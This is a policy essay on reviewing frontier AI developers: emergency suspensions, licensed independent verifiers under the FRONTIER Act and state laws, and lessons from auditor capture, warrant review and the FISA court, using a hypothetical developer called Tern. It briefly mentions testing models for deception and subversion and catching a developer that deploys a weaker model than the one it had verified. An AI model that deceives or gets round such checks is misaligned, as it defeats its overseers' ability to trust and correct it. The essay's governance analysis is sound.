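Emergency suspensions should be rarer, but they are more tempting to abuse because officials can act quickly on evidence that nobody else has seen. The reviewer's independence therefore matters more. Lin's final ruling came six months after the government's first move against Anthropic, but she had blocked the ban within weeks. That suggests a court could review a suspension fast enough to be useful if the law let the review start immediately.

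Accountability is harder to compare. Under section 8, Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, and the public would get a redacted version of every final order but no provisional ones. A court would normally publish its decision, whether provisional or final. But a secretary could lose their job for wrongly leaving a dangerous model on sale, whereas a judge would face only an appeal.

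An agency's expertise is useful to a court only if the agency puts it in writing. Section 8 requires a technical assessment before a full finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting the assessment. A Secretary who never published methods could suspend Tern's model for months without an engineer's written analysis, and the judge would have little to check besides the department's explanation.

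## Review by private verifiers

A government can license private firms to examine AI developers and report what they find, much as many countries license garages to test whether cars are roadworthy. The government decides which firms are qualified, but the developer usually chooses among them and pays for the review. A verifier that concludes Tern's filters are too weak risks losing Tern as a customer, because Tern can hire another firm the next year.

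Review by private verifiers has unusually broad support. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already back third-party auditing. The designs differ a lot, though, and most give the verifier less power than the word "verification" suggests.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Section 5 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would make every very large developer retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. A firm that wanted a licence would file a plan covering:

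- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and fixes;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how its methods would keep pace with the technology;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that benefits outweighed catastrophic risk in the models it assessed. The second finding would be hard to make because nobody can measure the risk precisely. Officials would probably read the requirement loosely. If they read it strictly, they might license nobody, and then no developer would have to hire an IVO, because that duty begins only a year after the first suitable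 licence.

On request, Tern would have to give a licensed IVO access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models it used only internally. Tern could impose confidentiality rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to Tern and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Tern couldn't withhold a bad report. Suppose the IVO reports on 1 June that Tern's monitoring would miss slow attacks. By 15 June Tern must describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO has until 22 June to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and by 1 July Tern must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If the IVO later learns something that overturns a favourable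 finding, it has seven days to file a supplement.

The 72-hour limit for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce starts only when the IVO makes its determination, so a hesitant IVO could spend weeks assessing the evidence before the limit applies.

The firm that does the separate yearly compliance audit needs no licence, but the bill bars it and the company it audits from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Section 5 doesn't repeat those rules for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. The statute itself therefore gives weaker protection to the IVO's review, which is the more important of the two.

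The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from that plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to meet the standard. An IVO could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. It might also encourage them to recommend many small fixes, to make it more likely that they had covered any later failure.

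### Whether a developer needs a favourable assessment

Under the July text, Tern could release a model without a favourable assessment. Tern could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its response, but Section 5 contains no penalty for selling a model that the IVO considers inadequately protected. If the opinion of 22 June is that Tern's fix won't work, Tern can send the opinion to the Under Secretary as required and keep selling the model.

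The government's main tool at that point is a suspension order, which it can issue only if a catastrophic risk is imminent. A model could therefore fall well short of the bill's standard for years without anyone having clear authority to make Tern improve it. The department might fill some of this gap, because the bill requires it to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer only to what IVOs must do.

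Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite seems to respond to this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. This still wouldn't be an approval unless the developer had to wait for the result.

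### California and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private verifiers on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how firms can apply for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how they can lose it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has skilled staff and stays independent of the companies it assesses. A company can pay its IVO market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO as a condition of developing or deploying AI in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

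Earlier versions of the bill went further. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's source, describes a new state commission on AI standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed another version that covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. Legislators removed the commission and the advanced-standard assessments before the final vote. The Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework. That description is fair, but so far verifiers have no guaranteed customers.

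AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells audits of the controls that companies need to comply with California law on AI. From 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency. Registration is mostly paperwork, consisting of contact details, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of the standards the auditor applies. Under the more substantial rules of conduct, an auditor can't check its own work or assign anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and it must keep its records for ten years. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. In the signed version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, the ban lasts only as long as the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with Tern the day after signing her report.

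Illinois was the first state to make frontier developers pay for an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own published safety plan. Auditors don't need a licence, but they need relevant experience and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. They see unredacted material, but the developer can redact the report it gives to state officials.

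New York also passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre also notes that the Illinois audits hold companies only to their own standards. Illinois can accept an equivalent federal audit in place of its own. The July version of the FRONTIER Act targeted SB 315 and other state laws, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though the rewritten bill would let stronger state laws stand.

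### Europe's notified bodies

Of the schemes covered here, only Europe's lets a private verifier keep an AI system off the market. These verifiers, called notified bodies, are organisations, usually companies, that a national authority has found competent to certify products and has reported to the European Commission. Where the EU AI Act requires a notified body's certificate, the maker can't legally sell the system without it.

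The EU AI Act rarely requires review by a notified body. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the maker checks its own quality management and technical documents against the act and signs a declaration. Makers of systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits can also assess themselves if they apply the official European standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, or a public authority in its place if police or immigration authorities will use the system. AI inside a product such as a medical device is subject to the rules for that product, so the software in a scanner may need outside certification because the scanner does.

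The maker chooses and pays the notified body, but two rules make it harder to shop around for approval. An applicant must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would see a harsh report, but nothing in section 5 would stop Tern from replacing the IVO that wrote it.

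| Scheme | Who chooses the verifier | What the verifier judges | Needed before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developer | Whether the developer followed its plan | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Developer | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its plan | No |
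| California SB 813 (law, designation rules due by 2028) | Any company that wants one | Risks of an AI system | No |
| California AB 1405 (law, registration from 2029) | Company under audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies (law, postponed) | Maker | Quality management and technical documents | Yes, for the systems that need a certificate |

### When companies choose and pay their auditors

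The best evidence on this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that required polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

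The researchers assigned factories at random to two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited some of the factories without warning to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'.

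Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but back-checks showed that 59% did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented the figures. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones.

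Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly where the new rules applied. So the old arrangement had been making ordinary professionals lie, and replacing them with better auditors would probably not have helped much. The researchers changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Studies of other industries found similar results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose the garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and garages that failed cars lost customers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the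 audit. These two studies are less conclusive than the Gujarat study because neither used random assignment.

A back-check in Gujarat could easily expose a false figure because it repeated a physical measurement of factory smoke and compared it with a legal limit. Whether Tern's safeguards are adequate is harder to check, because two honest verifiers could disagree, and a dishonest one could pass off a false finding as a difference of opinion. For AI, back-checks would work best on the parts of a report that someone can repeat, such as Tern's 40 attempts to break into test networks.

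### Delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators delegate even further, letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the reviewing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf while they stay on Boeing's payroll. It has relied on such people for decades because it can't employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner. On the 737 MAX, the FAA kept more of the work at first, then handed most of it to Boeing, including the review of new flight-control software called MCAS.

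MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first described it as a system for rare high-speed manoeuvres that could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, although it still relied on a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed had not.

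Boeing had a reason to keep that training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots had to train in a simulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks thought they had experienced undue pressure. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, each after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

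The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and allowed fines for managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA also took over the final check of every new 737 MAX, and gave part of that work back to Boeing only in September 2025. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's new structure was better but still left managers ways to punish the employees who act for the FAA through their pay.

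An IVO would be more independent than an engineer on Boeing's payroll, but independence wouldn't have ensured that the right people heard about the change. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since Tern must give its IVO access "upon request" and section 5 contains no general duty to volunteer information. If Tern quietly let a model run for longer without supervision, the IVO might not know to ask about it. A duty to notify the IVO of any change that affects an earlier finding would fix much of this problem.

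### What the certifier of PIP implants didn't inspect

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a notified body to certify them, and PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence when inspectors were due.

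TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP's factory, all announced in advance. It checked the company's quality system and design documents, but never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records could have shown which silicone PIP was buying. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010 when they inspected the factory, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

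The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical-device rules to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if something suggested that a device might not comply. The EU had already begun to tighten the rules, and notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

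An AI verifier could make the same mistake by studying Tern's plan and a test copy of its model while customers used a version with weaker filters. To prevent this, the IVO could compare the digital fingerprint of the model it tested with that of the model running on Tern's servers, on a day the IVO chose. It could also send ordinary-looking requests through a customer account that Tern didn't know about. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs enough access to compare the fingerprints, but whether they did so would depend on the methods in their licensed plans.

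### Skills, speed and shopping

Private verifiers still have advantages. They can offer salaries closer to what developers pay, and they can expand faster than an agency that needs new money from Congress. Some of the necessary skills already exist outside government, for example at Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's claims about subversion. Ten firms can also review ten developers at once, so a slow review of one model wouldn't delay the others.

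Fathom also argues that testing is changing too quickly for Congress to put one technique into law, so it would be better to license several verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work fails. If one verifier looks for deception by reading a model's internal activity and another uses long simulated tasks, the government could learn which approach finds more deception. A single agency might settle on one method and keep it for years.

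But this works only if verifiers compete to be accurate. Developers who choose their own verifier may prefer one that is quick, discreet and easy to satisfy, as New York's drivers apparently did. The small number of very large developers makes this worse. A Gujarat auditor who lost one factory still had others, but if there are six very large developers and four verifiers, losing one client could put a verifier out of business, so a developer would rarely need to make threats.

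### Four remedies

Random assignment would remove this threat, because Tern couldn't reward or punish an IVO by choosing the next one. With so few developers, it would be easy to run. The draw would have to exclude firms with conflicts of interest or without the right skills, and it might send a good cyber team to a developer whose main risk was biological. Random assignment would also remove the reward for good work, unless officials gave more assignments to IVOs whose findings had held up. That would preserve the competition Fathom wants, but the government, rather than the developers, would judge the results.

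Random assignment should be paired with pooled fees. Developers would pay into a government fund, which would pay the IVOs at a fixed rate. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so the mechanism wouldn't be new. If six developers paid $10 million each, the fund would have $60 million a year, four times CAISI's budget. The rate must be high enough to cover a thorough assessment, or IVOs will save money by examining less.

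Back-checks matter because neither remedy gives an IVO a reason to work hard. Suppose Tern's contract brings its IVO $5 million in profit, which the IVO would lose by reporting a serious flaw. Its licence, which it would lose if caught concealing the flaw, is worth $30 million in future profits. If officials recheck one assessment in five, and a recheck exposes a concealed flaw half the time, concealment costs the IVO an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $3 million, which is less than the $5 million it would lose by reporting the flaw. Rechecking two assessments in five would raise the expected cost to $6 million, making it more profitable to report the flaw. With random assignment the IVO has no $5 million to protect, so even occasional rechecks would help. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but doesn't require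 her to do so for a random sample.

Rotation, which makes a developer change verifiers every few years, has weaker support. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, so familiarity does seem to make them more lenient. But Gujarat already limited how many years in a row an auditor could check the same factory, and auditors still reported false figures. Each replacement auditor also wanted factories to hire them again. For AI, rotation would mean losing knowledge as well, because a new IVO might need months to understand a developer's systems. Changing the lead assessor while keeping the firm would preserve some of that knowledge.

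Verifiers might also be more careful if the people they harmed could sue them. The FRONTIER Act rules out almost all such claims. If a model causes a catastrophe, people can sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion because an IVO had lied could recover nothing from it. The reason for this protection is that one catastrophe could cost far more than any verifier is worth, so without it few firms would take the work and fewer insurers would cover them. Courts have disagreed about the liability of the certifier TÜV Rheinland over PIP implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against it in 2017, while a Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021.

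Capping an IVO's liability would be a sensible compromise. Congress could make an IVO pay up to, say, ten times its fee for careless work, with no cap for deliberate lies. On a $10 million contract, the cap would be $100 million, which insurers might agree to cover. An insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to ask how the IVO had tested the model, and this would add a check that neither the developer nor the government controlled.

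## How an application nobody opposes is examined

When nobody opposes an application, the reviewer works from facts that the applicant picked. Tern's table of 40 break-in attempts doesn't show that its software cut nine of them short, and nothing in the table would prompt a reviewer to ask for the logs. A lawyer paid to stop Tern would ask for them immediately.

The people with the best reason to object to an application usually can't. Customers of an electricity company that Tern's model could attack won't know that Tern has applied for approval, and Tern couldn't safely let them read a file that explains how to attack electricity companies. Similarly, police can't warn a suspect that they want to search his house, because he would move the evidence. A nuclear regulator announces applications and invites neighbours to object, but a neighbour who wants to argue about cooling pumps has to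 find and pay an engineer. People affected by an AI application would face both problems, because the application would be secret and they would have to pay for expert help to challenge it.

### Search warrants in Utah

An American police officer who wants to search a home normally needs a warrant. She submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, which roughly means a reasonable basis for believing that evidence of a crime is in the home. The judge usually hears from nobody else. The approval is also hard to undo, because courts often let prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith.

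Utah handles warrant applications entirely online. The officer picks a template and fills in the facts, the system alerts the judge on call, and the judge opens the affidavit and approves or denies it. Because the system records each step to the second, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, could measure how long judges took to review 33,465 applications between March 2017 and January 2020. More than 3,200 officers filed these applications, and nearly 120 judges reviewed them.

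The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. Judges were quicker to approve (2:50) than to deny (6:54), and they finished about one review in ten within a minute. They approved over 93% of applications on the first try and 98% in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew. The short review times are stronger evidence of cursory review than the approval rate, which could be high because most of the applications were good.

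Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, and judges are probably faster. Even at 650 words a minute, the fastest speed the researchers tried, judges could not have finished a substantial share of the affidavits they approved. The researchers estimate that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of them. An affidavit's length was barely correlated with the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though each extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute after the researchers controlled for other differences. The recorded times may overstate how long judges spent reading, because they include time spent editing the warrant.

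When reporters found similar speeds in an earlier set of warrants, court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge might be taking a second look at an application he had already denied, or reading one of several with the same facts. That is a fair point, but the results barely changed when de Figueiredo and colleagues ran separate checks excluding resubmissions, near-identical affidavits and requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers. Utah's judiciary still objects to the study, and told KSL NewsRadio that it contained inaccuracies and methodological problems.

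The researchers acknowledge a bigger limitation, which is that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. They also could not compare good applications with bad ones, because Utah's agencies had not kept the text of the applications that judges denied. An AI approval law could easily avoid this by requiring the reviewer to keep every refused or withdrawn application. The study covers only one state, though a reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, thinks other states probably have the same shortcomings.

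To see whether speed led to mistakes, the researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. Most seemed justified, but several were weakly justified. One judge let police take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, although police never explained in the affidavit what the DNA would show. In a separate sample of warrants reviewed in under a minute, one judge had taken 46 seconds to approve a request of almost 2,700 words to enter a home at night without knocking. Another approved the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" in 39 seconds without noticing that the warrant didn't identify its owner.

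A careful reader would have caught the iPhone mistake without an opponent's help, but careful reading is much less likely to reveal a false or missing fact. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor while searching her home under a warrant, and a detective later pleaded guilty to helping falsify the affidavit. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. Even if she had spent an hour on that one, she would have had no witness to contradict the police.

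Officers also learned which judges to avoid. Some judges approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%, and several officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more lenient judge came on shift. If one AI reviewer were known to be lenient, developers would time their applications the same way, so the agency should assign reviewers at random.

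Campaigners in Utah proposed making judges explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). De Figueiredo and colleagues prefer random audits, in which another judge rechecks some decisions. They doubt that a minimum reading time would help, because a judge could open the affidavit and do something else until the time was up.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews applications far more slowly. Its judges decide whether the government may secretly wiretap or search people in the United States whom it suspects of working for a foreign power. The Justice Department applies, usually for the FBI, and the target rarely finds out. The department must submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers read the draft and ask questions, and the judge may tell the department that he won't grant the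 application as written.

Because of that exchange, counting only final applications makes it look as though the judges changed very little. The Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress figures for 2025 counted both ways. Counting from the drafts, the court received 257 applications for wiretaps or searches. It granted 157 without substantive changes, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused 39%. Counting only the 254 final applications, the department reported eight modifications.

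The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that in 2024 the court decided 307 applications of the same kinds. It changed or partly denied 79 of them, about 26%, and denied none in full. Only substantive changes count, such as a shorter period of surveillance or a narrower description of the target. If a judge's question leads the government to add facts to its application, that doesn't count unless the order changes too, so even the higher figures leave out some of the court's work.

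All this suggests that the judges and their staff read the applications they receive and challenge them. They still have no way to know what the FBI left out, and the Carter Page case showed that it can leave out a lot.

### The Carter Page applications

Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI suspected that he was working with Russian intelligence. Between October 2016 and June 2017 the court granted four orders in a row to monitor him, each signed by a different judge. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

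The FBI cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as a reason for suspicion. Another US agency had told the FBI that it had approved Page as an "operational contact" for several years, and that Page had told the agency about some of those contacts. The FBI left this out, though it would have changed how the rest of the file read. The FBI also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy. By the later applications it had interviewed a main source for those reports, whose account raised doubts about them, but it didn't pass the doubts on.

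Before the last application, an FBI agent asked whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the orders, but he was not satisfied with the explanations for the errors.

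Four federal judges approved these applications, and a more suspicious judge might not have done better. She could have asked whether Page had ever helped an American agency, but she would have had to think of the question herself, and by the fourth application someone at the FBI was willing to falsify the answer.

### The wider audit of surveillance files

Horowitz then checked whether the problem went beyond one politically sensitive case. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in a surveillance application. His staff picked 29 applications involving Americans or permanent residents, from eight FBI offices. The FBI couldn't find the file for four. His staff found apparent errors or unsupported statements in each of the other 25, about 20 per application on average.

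Most of these were minor. The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and found 209 errors, four of which it considered material. In his final report in 2021, Horowitz added that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had authorised since 2015 had a missing or incomplete file. That looks more like sloppy record-keeping than routine deception.

However, the auditors were checking whether each statement in the application had a document behind it, not searching the FBI's other records for facts the application should have mentioned. An application could pass that audit and still leave out the most important thing about its target. In 2020 the Justice Department began to check some applications for completeness as well as accuracy, which takes longer because the checker has to read the whole case file.

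The difference matters just as much for AI. An auditor could confirm that Tern's model broke into 3 of 40 networks, that the logs match the table and that the table matches the summary. Tern would pass the audit without anyone learning that it had left out another 40 attempts from the week before, when the results were less favorable.

### Outside advisers to the court

Congress gave the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a partial substitute for an opponent in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed how much surveillance the court had approved in secret. The court keeps a list of outsiders with security clearances, mostly lawyers, who can act as amici curiae ("friends of the court"). It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate.

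The amici are experienced, but the court seldom calls on them. The Administrative Office reports that in 2024 the surveillance court and its appeals court made seven appointments, involving five people, while the surveillance court received more than 350 applications. The rule might not have helped Page either, because the problem in his case was missing facts rather than a new question of law. An amicus also generally sees the government's account of a case and can't interview the agents.

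In April 2024 Congress went further. The court must now normally appoint an amicus for the yearly review of the Section 702 programme, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Applicants have new duties to disclose information that could undermine an application. When the government applies to wiretap an American, the presiding judge must designate lawyers to give the judge handling the case a written analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses. These lawyers come closest to a regular opponent, because they analyse applications even if no judge has noticed anything unusual.

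It is too early to say how much difference the changes have made. In a January 2025 opinion released by ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the court refused a surveillance application after appointing an amicus to advise it, because the government hadn't shown probable cause for each place it wanted to monitor. The amicus may have persuaded the judge, or the judge may have appointed one because he already had doubts. The newsletter Executive Functions reported that in March 2026 a judge renewed the Section 702 programme for another year while raising concerns about tools that could search Americans' information.

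### Nuclear hearings that nobody asked for

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, and withheld a report in which its own safety advisers expressed doubts. Congress was angry about the secrecy, and from 1957 it required a public hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objected. In 1962 it relaxed the rule for licences to operate a finished reactor, which now need a hearing only if someone with a stake in the outcome asks for one.

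For decades, panels called licensing boards ran most of these hearings. A board has three members: one who knows how to conduct a legal proceeding and two who are usually scientists or engineers. That gives a board a big advantage over an ordinary court, because a member who has worked on reactors can see for herself that a safety calculation assumes too small an earthquake. The same arrangement would suit frontier AI, perhaps with a lawyer, a computer security specialist and someone who has trained large models.

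A board's review depends on whether anyone objects. If a neighbour challenges the earthquake calculation, the board hears both sides and decides for itself whether the calculation is right. Otherwise, it asks only whether the regulator's staff reviewed the calculation adequately, including which earthquake they assumed, who checked the company's figures, and whether the staff's conclusion follows. In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing, told its boards not to repeat the staff's work on uncontested issues.

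In 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a rule that had boards ignore environmental issues no party had raised. The court said the regulator couldn't sit back like an umpire and wait for two sides to argue. So even in an uncontested case, someone at the NRC has to weigh the environmental costs and benefits independently.

Checking the staff's review is a sensible way to save effort, since the staff may have spent years on an application. But by the time of the hearing, the staff have already concluded that the reactor is safe, and they come to defend that conclusion. The company wants the same result, so only the people asking the questions have a reason to find fault.

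These hearings have tended to produce extra conditions or clearer explanations rather than refusals. In 2012, after an uncontested hearing, the NRC's commissioners approved two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina but required tests of certain emergency cooling valves and plans for coping if an extreme natural event cut off the power. These were useful improvements, but it's hard to tell whether the staff would have asked for them anyway, or how many other mistakes the staff fixed beforehand because they expected questions.

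The main drawback is delay. Kairos Power applied to build a small test reactor, Hermes, in Tennessee. NRC staff finished their environmental review in August 2023, the commissioners held a hearing in October, and they approved the project in December, about four months after the staff finished, although no one opposed it. In 2024 the commissioners made written hearings the normal method. They approved Kairos's next project, Hermes 2, about three months after the staff finished, though its close similarity to the first design may also have shortened the time.

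President Trump's order of May 2025 went further. It required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, streamline its hearings, and issue the final rules by November 2026. A bill introduced in Congress the same year proposed abolishing the uncontested hearing. Its supporters have a reasonable case, because an extra round of questions about a nearly finished review looks wasteful if it almost never changes the decision.

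Four months would be far too long for AI, since Tern might have a new model by then, but a shorter version could still be worth having. The board could send the agency's reviewers written questions, give them a week to answer, and publish whatever the security rules allow. Reviewers are more likely to ask Tern about a two-hour time limit first if they know a specialist will ask why they accepted it.

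### Substitutes for an opponent

The cheapest substitute for an opponent is to make the applicant disclose the facts that count against it. Ethics rules in most American states already require this of lawyers who appear before a judge without an opponent. But the person who signs may not know the facts. The Justice Department lawyers in the Page case depended on what the FBI told them, and Tern's lawyers may never have heard of a time limit that an engineer set in a configuration file.

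A law could reduce this problem by listing what the developer must disclose, instead of asking for anything "relevant". The list might include every test the developer stopped early, every result it discarded and every written objection from its staff. The engineer who ran the tests should sign this disclosure herself. Tern would then have to lie to leave out the nine attempts, whereas under a vaguer rule it could say it hadn't thought they mattered.

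The agency could also assign one of its staff to argue for refusal. She would get the same file as her colleagues, write the strongest case against Tern and be able to demand logs. Unlike the author of a dissent report inside OpenAI, she wouldn't be criticising her own managers' product. The job could become a formality. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups came up with more and better ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone was told to play devil's advocate. If anyone on the review team has real doubts about Tern's model, the agency should give that person the job.

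A funded public advocate would be more independent. Most American states have an office that represents consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office employs its own lawyers and economists, questions the company's witnesses and can appeal if the regulator gives the company too much. An AI advocate with 30 staff would cost about $9 million a year, at the $300,000 per person used in the earlier estimate for CAISI. That would be good value if Congress also let the advocate challenge approvals in court, which hardly anyone can do now.

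Cleared outside experts would cost less because the reviewer could call on them only when needed. The drawback, as the surveillance court shows, is that somebody has to decide when that is. For AI it would be better to appoint an expert automatically whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, and to let her run her own tests as well as reading Tern's results. Such experts may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to.

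Public comment is useful for anything the developer can publish. If Tern's safety plan relies on a benchmark that researchers know is flawed, one of them will probably say so within days. But outsiders can't comment on logs they haven't seen, and the most worrying evidence about a cyber or biological risk is what Tern has the best reason to keep secret.

| Substitute | What it could find in Tern's application | Main weakness |
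|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose adverse facts | The nine shortened attempts, if the law requires a list of them | The person who signs may not know, or may lie |
| Agency staff arguing for refusal | Weak reasoning, and missing facts if they can demand logs | Can turn into a ritual |
| Funded public advocate | The same, with a chance to appeal against a bad approval | Costs more, and needs legal access to secret files |
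| Cleared outside experts | Technical mistakes in the secret parts | Few qualified people without ties to developers |
| Public comment | Mistakes in the published plan | Can't reach secret evidence |
| Random deep audits | Omissions that show up in the developer's records | May come too late |

For frontier models, the itemised duty to disclose and the public advocate would be the best combination. The advocate can use the list to decide where to look, and a developer is less likely to leave items off the list if it expects someone hostile to read it.

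### Why random audits suit warrants better than AI

Random audits work because applicants don't know which of their filings the agency will audit in depth. Suppose it audits 20% of filings this way, and an audit finds a given omission 70% of the time. The chance of catching the omission in any one filing is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. If an applicant makes the same omission in five filings, and the agency picks filings independently, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%.

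| Filings with the same omission | Chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 95% |

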